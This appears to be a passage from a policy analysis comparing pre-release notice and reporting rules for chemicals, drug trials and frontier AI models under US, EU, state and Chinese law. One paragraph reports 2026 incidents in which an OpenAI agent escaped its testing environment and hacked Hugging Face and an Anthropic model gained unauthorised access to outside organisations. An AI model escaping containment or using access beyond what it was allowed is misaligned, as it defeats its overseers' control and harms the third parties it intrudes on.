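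The queue has persisted even though companies now file far fewer notices. EPA received 450 valid notices in fiscal 2017 and 192 in fiscal 2024. The American Chemistry Council links the fall to uncertainty about review times, which is plausible. Fees may also have deterred some companies. The steepest drop in EPA's figures, from 413 notices to 202, came in fiscal 2019, which began in the month EPA finalised a new fee rule.

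EPA rarely refuses a chemical outright. It completed 2,267 notices between the amendment and 1 April 2025. It allowed 777 chemicals without restrictions and 1,001 with restrictions, and companies withdrew 466 notices. EPA kept only 23 chemicals off the market, some just until the company had done more tests, and a federal appeals court later threw out nine of the orders blocking them. EPA thus imposed restrictions after 44% of notices, whereas before 2016 it made a determination of any kind on only about 20%. The amendment clearly led to more control over new chemicals, but it is harder to say how much harm this prevented, because EPA must now issue an order whenever it has too little information, even for chemicals that would have proved harmless.

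### First drug trials

Before testing a new drug on people, its developer files an investigational new drug application with the FDA. Under the FDA's *SOPP 8201* (2026), which covers vaccines, gene therapies and other biological products, the application takes effect 30 calendar days after the FDA receives it unless the agency imposes a clinical hold. A hold is an order that delays a proposed trial or suspends one already under way. The exception is trials that enrol people without their informed consent, which need the FDA's written authorisation to start.

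Reviewers aim to send the sponsor any questions by day 21 of the 30-day review. They give their recommendation to a division director at least two working days before the deadline, and the director decides whether to impose a hold. Before imposing one, the FDA must try to resolve the problem with the sponsor, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. If it can't, it tells the sponsor about the hold by the deadline, often by telephone or email, and has another 30 days to explain its reasons in a letter.

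FDA's *IND Application Procedures* lists the grounds for a hold. The FDA may stop a phase 1 trial, the earliest kind, if it would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury. It may also do so if the investigators are unqualified, if the brochure describing the drug to them is misleading or materially incomplete, or if the application lacks the information needed to assess the risks. It may also stop a trial for a life-threatening disease that excludes men or women because of possible harm to their fertility or future children. In later phases, the FDA may also put a trial on hold if its design clearly cannot meet its aims. As an example of a reason for a hold, the agency cites a plan to give every volunteer a drug at the same time when the drug could cause a sudden, unpredictable reaction.

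The FDA can put a trial on hold because information is missing, without having to show that the drug is dangerous. It can also order the hold without going to court. The sponsor can start the trial if the FDA does not object during the waiting period, but still carries much of the burden of proof.

It is hard to establish from outside the FDA how often it imposes holds. The trade publication Pink Sheet obtained figures from the FDA's biologics centre through a freedom of information request. Its *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023) reported 65 holds for part of 2023, 40 of them for gene and cell therapies. Two senior members of a House health subcommittee had complained that year that the centre seemed to be using holds for problems it could have resolved by talking to sponsors. The FDA's separate drug centre received 1,960 applications in 2025, according to the FDA's *CDER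 Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic IND Receipts*, so any estimate of a hold rate has to use holds and applications from the same centre.

To lift a hold, the sponsor must address every problem in the FDA's letter. The FDA has 30 days to respond once it receives a complete answer, but this time the sponsor may not proceed until the agency says so. Some problems take much longer to fix than the initial wait. The Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Enhancing Early-Stage Drug Development in the United States* (2026) cites a study of gene and cell therapy applications from 2020 to 2022, in which holds over manufacturing problems took six months to resolve on average.

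The foundation's report came out of a roundtable funded by the biotechnology industry's trade group, and it mostly favours lighter rules. But it also found that companies did not always welcome the FDA's silence. The agency confirms in writing that some trials may proceed and says nothing about others. Developers reported having to justify the missing letter to investors, and some trial sites refused to start without one. Their caution had some basis, since the FDA has occasionally sent comments after the 30 days were over. The roundtable therefore asked the FDA to send timely confirmations consistently across its divisions. In practice, investors and hospitals can insist on written confirmation even when the law lets a company proceed without it.

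### What the filings contain

The 30-day wait follows a long period of preparation. According to the guide *Practical considerations in the establishment of psychedelic research programs*, an application must include an investigational plan, the trial protocol, the investigator's brochure, manufacturing information, and pharmacology and toxicology data. The Reagan-Udall Foundation reports that the safety studies alone typically take 12 to 18 months. In April 2026, Martin Makary, then head of the FDA, said that sponsors waited about 380 days on average between asking for a preliminary meeting and getting the go-ahead, compared with 220 days in China (Cooley, *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials*, 2026).

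A chemical notice requires much less new evidence. The company must describe the chemical, its uses, and the expected environmental releases and worker exposure, and submit any health and environmental information it has. It need not run any tests before filing unless a separate EPA rule, order or agreement requires them. When studies are missing, EPA staff may use computer models to predict the risks. EPA reviewers may therefore have to produce part of the evidence themselves, while FDA reviewers mostly check evidence that a sponsor has spent a year or more producing. This helps explain why 30 days can be enough for the FDA when 90 are too few for EPA.

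| | Chemicals before 2016 | Chemicals since 2016 | First drug trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated wait | 90 days, plus up to 90 | 90 days, plus up to 90 | 30 days |
| Evidence in the filing | Mostly what the company already has | Mostly what the company already has | New safety and manufacturing studies |
| If the regulator is silent | The company may start | The company may not start | The sponsor may start |
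| How the regulator objects | An order that the company can block, then a court | Its own order | Its own order |

A mistaken failure to object is also easier to contain for a first drug trial than for a new chemical. A first trial usually involves few people, the FDA can suspend it later, and the sponsor still needs approval before selling the drug. A company whose chemical clears review without restrictions can make any amount of it. EPA can regulate a chemical already on sale, but it has been slow to do so. GAO found that EPA missed nearly all its deadlines after the first step for the initial ten such chemicals it reviewed under the 2016 law. The case for requiring a finding is therefore stronger before a chemical goes on sale than before a small trial. Some countries require even less of their regulators at the trial stage. In Australia, the sponsor of an early trial can notify the national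 regulator, which does not assess the data, and leave the scientific review to an ethics committee. The FDA has proposed an optional notification route for some phase 1 trials.

Congress changed the chemical rule so that companies need EPA's approval rather than only having to wait, but it kept the stated 90-day deadline. In 2010, a solvent maker could start production if 90 days passed without an extension or any word from EPA. A company in the same position in 2026 may not start, though it can usually get its fee back.

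## Reporting training runs under the 2023 executive order

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to make AI developers report on their most powerful models, including models they were only planning. The order set no waiting period and gave the department no power to object to a training run or a release. Of the four regimes described earlier for the imaginary model Heron, the order comes closest to notify-and-release, except that developers also had to tell the government about training.

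### What section 4.2 required

Section 4.2 of the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), set reporting duties for companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defines these as general-purpose models that are trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and do well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples include helping non-experts to make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks and escaping human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses, or if it was not yet dangerous but could easily be modified to become so.

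Each company had to report to the government "on an ongoing basis". It had to describe any training it was doing or planning, and how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers. It also had to say who owned the model's weights, who held them, and how they were protected from theft. Finally, it had to provide the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and explain what it had done about the problems they found.

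The duty to report test results was weaker than it looks. The order told the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department, to write guidance on red-team testing. Until that guidance existed, a company had to report the results of any tests it had run on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, on influencing real or virtual events, and on a model's ability to copy itself, but a company that had run no such tests had nothing to report. When reporting began in January 2024, AI companies had committed to certain categories of test but did not yet have to follow a common standard, according to Boak's *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (2024).

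The order separately required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a computing cluster above a certain size to report its location and total computing power. Developers train models on these clusters, which are large groups of linked chips. Because the requirement applied to cloud companies and other owners as well as AI developers, officials could learn where someone might train a very large model even if no developer had announced one.

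The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring US cloud providers to report when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large model that could help in cyberattacks. The report would have to identify the customer and disclose the training run. Providers would also have to obtain the same information from any foreign company that resold their services, and make sure resellers verified their customers' identities. These provisions relied on emergency economic powers, while the order's other duties relied on the Defense Production Act, and they would not bind providers until the regulations took effect. In January 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the department was "beginning the process", according to Bloomberg Law's *US Wants Cloud Firms to Report Foreign Users Building AI* (2024), and it had a draft rule by the end of that month.

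### Which models and clusters counted

The order left it to the Secretary of Commerce to define the thresholds that would trigger each duty, and it set interim thresholds to apply until then. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed slightly different thresholds.

| Subject | Executive order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Most models | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | The same |
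| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA | More than 10²³ operations in training | Left to a separate survey |
| Computing clusters | A theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second, in one data centre, with links faster than 100 gigabits a second | A theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations a second, with links faster than 300 gigabits a second |
| Foreign customers of cloud providers | More than 10²⁶ operations, on a cluster that meets the order's conditions | Not covered |

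A developer can estimate a model's training compute in advance from its size and the amount of training data. Training takes about six operations for every parameter and every token, a token being a word or part of a word. Two of the six come from running the model on the token, which takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The other four come from working out how to adjust the parameters, which takes about twice as much arithmetic. If N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the training compute C is

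C ≈ 6 × N × D

Suppose that Alder, the company that made Heron, plans a new model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training data. The estimate is

6 × 10¹² × (1.7 × 10¹³) = 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations

This total is just above the threshold, so Alder must report. With 16 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10²⁵, and Alder would not have to report. The threshold for biological models is a thousand times lower. A biological model with 20 billion parameters would pass it after training on about 850 billion tokens.

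The answer also depends on what counts as one operation. Chips often perform a multiplication and an addition as a single step. If Alder counted each pair as one operation, its total would be 5.1 × 10²⁵, well below the threshold. The proposed rule counts each pair as two operations.

A cluster at the reporting threshold could in theory perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Real training uses only part of a cluster's theoretical speed, and at 40% the job would take about a month. Such a cluster would need about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a very large number for the time. The H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common for training. Alder could train the same model on 25,000 chips in about four months. It would still have to report the model, but the owner of the chips would not have to report the cluster.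 A foreign developer could rent those 25,000 chips from an American cloud provider without meeting the interim trigger for cloud reports, which required both a large training run and a large cluster.

### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Congress had passed no law specifically requiring AI companies to make these reports. Biden relied instead on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law that lets the president influence American industry for national defence, for example by making companies prioritise certain government contracts. The order does not specify which part of the Act it uses. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) identifies it as section 705, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when it is necessary or appropriate for administering the Act. The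 Commerce Department had mainly used section 705 to survey industries that matter to the military, and last surveyed the American AI industry in 1994.

Critics argued that the order stretched the Act beyond its purpose. Mehra (2025) makes the fullest case in *Executive Orders on AI*, a paper from the free-market Mercatus Center. Section 705 covers only information the government needs to administer the Act, which Mehra reads as a law for securing the supply of goods critical to national defence. Presidents had used the Act to expand mining, speed up the Trans-Alaska Pipeline and obtain ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. AI was not in short supply, and Mehra thought the reports would mostly help the government prepare future regulation. Courts might also have applied the major questions doctrine, under which they hesitate to find that Congress gave the executive a power of great economic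 or political significance without saying so clearly.

Some members of Congress had raised similar objections. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz complained of "expansive, invasive, and novel requirements that Congress never expressly enacted into law". Representative Jay Obernolte told Raimondo at a hearing that Congress had intended the Act for wartime. She cited other uses of it in reply, such as for semiconductors, according to *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024) by Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group that opposed the order's use of the Act.

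Bullock and colleagues found the main legal objections unconvincing. Section 705 does not require a national emergency, and the Act defines national defence broadly enough to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. They also rejected the argument that a law about production cannot authorize questions about safety, reasoning that safety testing is part of making a sophisticated product. In 2018 the Commerce Department used section 705 to study the supply chain of the C-17 military aircraft, and more than ten pages of its report covered spending on physical and computer security.

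The department gave its own justification in its proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024). It said that makers of military vehicles, satellites and cybersecurity software were already building AI into their products, so the government needed to know which models would be available to them, whether the models were reliable, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. The government also needed to know about dangerous capabilities so that it could prepare for adversaries using them. On this account, a red-team result is information about a defence supplier's product, even if the model also has civilian uses.

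The department had the better argument on the wording of section 705. Some of the aims that Mehra criticises, such as labelling AI-generated content, come from the order's opening sections, which describe the purposes of the whole order. Section 4.2 refers specifically to national defence and critical infrastructure. The cost was also modest for a major question. The department estimated that companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year complying with its proposed rule, which would cost $2.5 million even at $500 an hour. Mehra feared larger costs from delayed products, but neither the order nor the proposed rule required developers to delay anything. Mehra accepted that a president could probably require AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities if the order focused on foreign threats, so part of the disagreement was over how Biden had justified the reporting duty.

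The objection to the order's duration is harder to answer. Earlier surveys recorded the state of an industry at a single time, whereas the order's reporting duty had no end date, which Bullock and colleagues acknowledged was unusual. They also noted that President George H. W. Bush had warned in 1992 against using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime. His remark had no legal force, but it shows that unease about the power predated its use on AI. President Trump revoked the order before any court had ruled on its use of the Act.

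In any case, Section 705 would not have supported a waiting period, because it only lets the government obtain information. Bullock and colleagues considered whether other parts of the Act could support a licensing system. The government can allocate scarce materials, and in theory it could use this power to reserve AI chips for developers that met its conditions. They thought this unlikely because no president had used the power since the end of the Cold War, and they expected a full licensing system to need new legislation.

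### The first survey and the proposed rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. It was mandatory for companies that BIS had identified as developing or planning models covered by the order. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that companies would have to inform the department every time they trained a new large language model and share the safety data. By July the department had published almost nothing about the survey's contents. That autumn it said companies had reported their red-team results, training plans and large computing clusters.

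The Act generally keeps such answers confidential. A description of how a company guards its weights would help a thief, and a training plan would help a competitor. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. Cruz worried that some officials who might see it had close ties to the leading AI companies. But confidentiality also means that outsiders cannot tell how complete the answers were, or whether anyone in government acted on them.

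On 11 September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed to make the reports regular. BIS said this would help it understand the capabilities and security of the most advanced systems, and would build on its long experience of surveying the defence industry (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). A company would have to email a notification every quarter if it was carrying out a training run above 10²⁶ operations or acquiring a large computing cluster, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would then send detailed questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have seven days to clarify an answer and 14 to correct an incomplete one. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters.

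BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. It noted that 10²⁶ operations was more than all or virtually all existing models had needed, so many of the early notifications would probably have concerned planned training runs. If 15 companies shared the estimated 5,000 hours equally, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or 83 a quarter, and the quarterly figure is between the FTC's estimates for a filing on its old and new merger forms. This would have been a small amount of work for companies that could afford such large training runs. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to the use of compute thresholds.

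Under the proposed timetable, BIS would often have received information too late to affect a release. Suppose the rule had been in force in 2025 and Alder had wanted to train its trillion-parameter model on a cluster just above the threshold. If it had decided on the run by 15 April, that day's notification would have had to include it. BIS could have sent questions before training began on 1 May, and Alder would have answered them around the time training ended. Those answers could have covered its plans and security but not the results of tests on a finished model.

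Suppose Alder had decided on the run on 20 April. Its next notification would not have been due until 15 July, so it could legally have trained the model in May, tested it in June and released it on 1 July. BIS would have learned of the model from the notification two weeks after its release, and might have waited until August for the test results. A duty to notify BIS before starting a run, or before releasing a model, would have prevented this even without a waiting period.

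Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". That aim went further than the order and the proposed rule. Through them, officials could have learned about some models before release, but neither document required a developer to hold a model back until officials had seen its results.

### What officials could do with the reports

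The reports could still have been useful for planning. Officials who knew that three companies intended to finish much larger models in the autumn could have recruited testers over the summer and warned the people who protect government networks. They could also have compared the reports on training with those on clusters. If a company had a cluster that could train a reportable model every month but disclosed no training for a year, officials would have had reason to ask how it was using the cluster. Reports on security could have helped more directly, because intelligence agencies may know of a threat to model weights that the developer does not.

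Section 705 let the government check what companies told it, including by inspecting their premises and taking sworn testimony. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) puts the maximum fine for withholding information at $10,000, less than a fifth of what a company can owe for a single day of violating the merger rules. The Defense Production Act also allows a prison sentence of up to a year for a wilful failure, which might deter executives more than the fine. But a company that reported everything on time faced no penalty under these reporting duties for releasing a dangerous model.

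If Alder's testers had found that the new model gave real help to someone trying to make a dangerous virus, Alder would have had to report the result and describe its safeguards. It could then have released the model the same day, even as downloadable weights. Officials could have asked Alder to wait, and many companies would probably have agreed, if only to avoid a public dispute with the White House. If Alder had refused, officials would have had to find another law that applied. An antitrust agency reviewing a merger could at least have extended the waiting period by making a second request for information.

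The reporting duties therefore gave the government an easy way to get information, but they protected the public only if the developer acted on what it found, either by choice or because officials persuaded it to. They also gave little help with dangers the developer had not looked for. A waiting period alone would not have uncovered those dangers, since officials would also have needed access to the model and the skill to test it.

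### After the revocation

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. BIS had not finalised its proposed reporting rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as unfinished in a version based on a November 2024 copy. The rule for cloud providers was not final either. Reporting therefore ended after one survey and less than a year of further reports, before the regular system was fully in place. Trump's 2026 order relies on voluntary access instead.

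The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but left section 705 in place. A later president could use it to order another survey without a new law, as long as Congress keeps the Act in force. The Act's powers lapsed in October and November 2025, and most of them were due to expire again on 30 September 2026. A House bill described by the Congressional Research Service would extend them until 2031 and raise the maximum fine for withholding information to $100,000.

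The argument over the Act's proper scope has also outlasted the order. The Act featured in the Pentagon's February 2026 ultimatum to Anthropic, which Grantham-Philips covers in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026). In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that administrations of both parties have turned a wartime mobilisation law into a general-purpose tool of economic intervention. Congress could avoid that dispute by writing a reporting duty specifically for AI, and could attach a waiting period to it.

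## Notice rules in the European Union, the American states and China

The European Union has a permanent version of the reporting duty that lapsed in the United States. Since August 2025, developers have had to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, about any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, often before training begins. California, New York and Illinois rely mostly on documents that developers publish themselves. None of these laws makes a developer wait for a regulator before releasing a model. China's rules do require developers to wait in practice, although officials call the procedure a filing.

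### Notification under the EU AI Act

The duty to notify starts at the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, which the European Commission lists as under review. The Act classifies models above this threshold as having systemic risk, meaning roughly that their capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold this way if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

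Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the day its model meets the threshold or the day it knows the model will. Developers reserve chips and plan large training runs well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before training starts and to notify it then if the estimate is above the threshold. Alder's trillion-parameter model, from the earlier example, would need 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, about ten times the EU threshold. Even if Alder had made no estimate, the model would pass the threshold about a tenth of the way through training.

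The notification can be short. Alder would have to give its compute estimate to two significant figures and explain how it arrived at the number, but would not have to include test results, a description of safeguards or a release date.

Alder could argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. Alder would have to prove this, perhaps with actual or forecast test scores far below those of the leading models. It could not rely on its safeguards, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing a risk that still exists. Until the Commission decided, Alder could release the model but would have to meet all its duties, including the extra ones. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision.

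A developer that fails to notify the Commission risks a fine, and the Commission can classify the model without the developer's help. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in this class, leaving out trade secrets.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Commission learns from the notification how large a model is but almost nothing about how it behaves. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else a company should send. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff. Meta declined to sign, so it must show another way that it complies with the Act.

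Signatories send two main documents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Safety and Security Framework describes how the company assesses and reduces risks across all its models. The Model Report covers one model and explains why the company considers its risks acceptable.

Suppose Alder has signed the Code but has no framework yet. It decides on its trillion-parameter run on 20 April 2027, trains the model in May, tests it in June and releases it in Europe on 1 July. The table shows the latest date for each step.

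| Latest date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 May | Alder notifies the Commission, two weeks after deciding on the run |
| 1 June | Alder confirms its framework, four weeks after notifying |
| 8 June | Alder gives the AI Office the full framework, five business days after confirming it |
| 1 July | Alder releases the model and gives the AI Office the Model Report, or an interim version |
| 22 July | Alder provides the full Model Report, if it used the 15-business-day extension |

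Under the European rule, the notification arrives about eight weeks before the release. Under the quarterly reporting that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024, the notification for a training run decided on 20 April could have arrived two weeks after the release. The European rule is better here because its deadline is counted from the developer's decision rather than from the end of a quarter.

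Information about the model's behaviour comes much later, in a full Model Report that Alder may deliver on the day of release. The report contains the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each. It also describes the safeguards and their limitations, includes any available reports from outside evaluators, and outlines how Alder plans to develop the model over the next six months.

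If Alder uses the extension, officials may get the test results three weeks after the public gets the model. The interim report must explain why Alder considers the risks acceptable and describe any important changes to the wider risk landscape, but it does not have to include the test results. Alder can use the extension only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

The Code also requires a signatory to confirm its framework at least two weeks before release. This is not really a waiting period, because Alder could take five business days of the two weeks to send the document, and the AI Office has no special power to object in the time that remains. In the example, the deadline of four weeks after notification comes first anyway.

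According to Kodama and Chen, the Code recommends giving evaluation teams at least 20 business days of access to a model before its release, nearly as long as the first waiting period for a merger. But these teams are the company's own testers and the outside evaluators it engages, and the company then decides whether the risks are acceptable.

The duties have applied to newly released models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

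### The Commission's powers and their first use

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents and information under *Article 91* of the AI Act. Each request must set a deadline. The Commission can also evaluate a model, and Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that it may do so before release. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

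The strongest powers are in the European Commission's *Article 93*. If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk to the EU, the Commission may request measures to reduce that risk. It may also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary and appropriate. A company that refuses a request can be fined. Before making a request, the AI Office may open talks with the developer, and the Commission can make binding any commitments the developer offers.

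The Commission may use these powers at any time. A notification does not suspend a release, and the Commission keeps its powers even if it does not respond within the first 30 days. Suppose it receives Alder's notification on 4 May and does not respond. Alder may release the model on 1 July, and the Commission may still ask for its withdrawal in September, though withdrawal would not remove copies already downloaded.

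The EU system therefore resembles the notify-and-release regime described earlier for Heron, but with a stronger regulator. There, the regulator had to prove that Alder had broken a legal duty, whereas the Commission can ask for measures against a serious systemic risk even if the developer tested honestly and filed everything on time.

The Commission first used its powers within weeks. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports more than 30 recipients. The questions covered copyright, transparency and the safety of the most advanced models.

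The safety questions followed two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The two companies had volunteered documents that the AI Office judged insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these cases. One likely difficulty is that much of the Act concerns models on the market, and the OpenAI agent was still being tested.

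On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases" (KIberblick, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). Its known actions so far are requests for information. Critics have complained about the pace of enforcement and the resources behind it (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, October 2026). The Chinese financial news outlet Yicai reported that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, objected that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026).

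Staffing may limit the Commission more than the law does. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). With eight weeks' notice of Alder's release, the unit could ask for early test results and perhaps examine the model itself. But it would have to choose to do so, and Alder could release on schedule even if the unit had not finished.

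### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year count as "large" developers and have stricter duties. They must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, protect model weights and involve outside experts.

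A developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. The report covers basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must include a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say to what extent outside evaluators took part, though the law doesn't require it to use them.

Alder could post the report and release Heron at the same moment, without sending California officials a separate notification.

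Every three months, a large developer must send the California Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. The developer may set another reasonable schedule by telling the office in writing. Heron's summaries could cover its engineers' use of the model in February.

A summary can still be due after a model's release. If Alder sent its last one on 31 January, the next would normally be due at the end of April, two months after Heron's release. And the company only has to send a summary of its own assessment.

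A developer must report a critical safety incident, such as a model deceptively undermining its developer's controls, to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A report might alert officials to a problem before release, but the law does not require the developer to delay the release while they investigate. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, such as failing to publish a required document or to follow their own frameworks.

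New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as broadly similar to the California law, but with more detailed frameworks and a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. Large developers must also register with the state, so officials know which companies to watch, but registration doesn't start a waiting period before any particular release.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and also builds on published frameworks. It mainly adds an annual independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028. An auditor can check whether a company did what it promised in its framework, which is hard for officials to do from a published report. But because the audits are annual, if Alder's auditor finished in January and Alder released Heron in March, the next audit might not examine the release for most of a year.

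Legislators considered stronger checks but dropped them. According to CSIS, an early version of the RAISE Act required outside evaluations, and California's legislature added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but later removed it. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. CSIS looked for a similar provision in newer bills in four states and found none.

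*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer and colleagues, defends the lighter approach, arguing that AI changes too quickly for legislators to know which rules will work. Legislators who act too early may entrench a bad policy, but waiting leaves the public exposed. Disclosure gives them evidence for later rules in the meantime. This is a good argument against fixing detailed technical standards now, but a weaker one against a short waiting period, during which a regulator with capable testers could gather evidence from the model itself.

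### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They require a security assessment and a filing for services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". Officials apply this phrase to most public chatbots. The measures exempt research and internal use if the company does not offer the service to the public in mainland China.

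In China, a company that wants to open a chatbot to the public first assesses it against official security requirements. It then submits the results, with information about its training data and safeguards, to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. The office reviews the papers and can test the chatbot through accounts the company provides. If satisfied, it passes the application to the national regulator for further review. A service that passes receives a filing number and appears on a public list. A company that builds its service on a model that has already been filed can usually follow a simpler registration procedure.

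Under technical requirements issued in February 2024, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and the chatbot must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of 1,000. It must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample of harmless ones. Political content comes first on the list of risks, which also includes discrimination and breaches of privacy. A chatbot that was very good at breaking into computers could therefore still pass.

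Lawyers commonly tell companies to allow three to six months for the whole process. The Cyberspace Administration counted 302 filed services by the end of 2024, 238 of which had completed the process that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. It does not publish how many applications were refused or abandoned, so the figures cannot show how strict the review is.

In practice, a company in China is expected to have its filing number before it offers a chatbot to the public. Baidu, for example, unveiled its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, after the authorities had cleared it. The written rules, however, appear to allow notice after launch. The 2023 measures refer to earlier rules on recommendation algorithms, which let a company file within ten working days after its service starts and give officials 30 working days to register a complete filing.

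The measures contain no rule that lets a company launch if the regulator takes too long to respond. The company has to keep waiting, so the measures in effect require approval, as the American rules for new chemicals have since 2016.

### India's two-week experiment

On 1 March 2024 India's information technology ministry issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users AI models that were unreliable or still under test. The advisory gave no criteria, procedure or deadline for a decision. Start-up founders protested, and within days a minister said the ministry had meant the rule for large platforms, not start-ups. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement but still asked platforms to label unreliable output.

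### What officials know on release day

The table compares what the authorities would have by the day a large developer publicly released a new model, assuming the developer met every deadline but sent nothing early. For the EU, the comparison also assumes the developer had signed the Code.

| Authority | Before release day | On release day | Must the developer wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Compute estimate and company framework | Model Report, or an interim report that may lack test results | No |
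| California | Published framework and confidential summaries about internal use | The public transparency report | No |
| New York, from 2027 | Company registration and published framework | The public transparency report | No |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Published framework and, from 2028, any earlier audit | The public transparency report | No |
| China | Full application and the results of official reviews | Nothing further | Yes |

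Chinese officials know the most before the public gets access, but mainly about what the service will say. They might know how often Heron refuses politically sensitive questions without having tested whether it can write attack code. The EU Code requires signatories to assess the risk of offensive hacking, so a Model Report for Heron would have to cover its ability to write such code. California also requires large developers to assess the risk of autonomous cyberattacks, but its officials would see only the published summary.

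The Commission is best placed to learn more before a release, because it knows weeks ahead that a large model is coming and can demand documents by a deadline it sets. If it asked Alder on 4 May to send its test results as they came in, it could have most of them before 1 July. Without that request, it would get them on release day or up to three weeks later.

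## The 30-day access window in the 2026 executive order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites AI developers to give the federal government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with outside partners. A developer may decline, and the order gives officials no power to stop a release. The government nonetheless intervened twice that month without relying on the order. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two new models on 12 June, and by the end of the month the White House had persuaded OpenAI to hold back a third.

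### What section 3 offers developers

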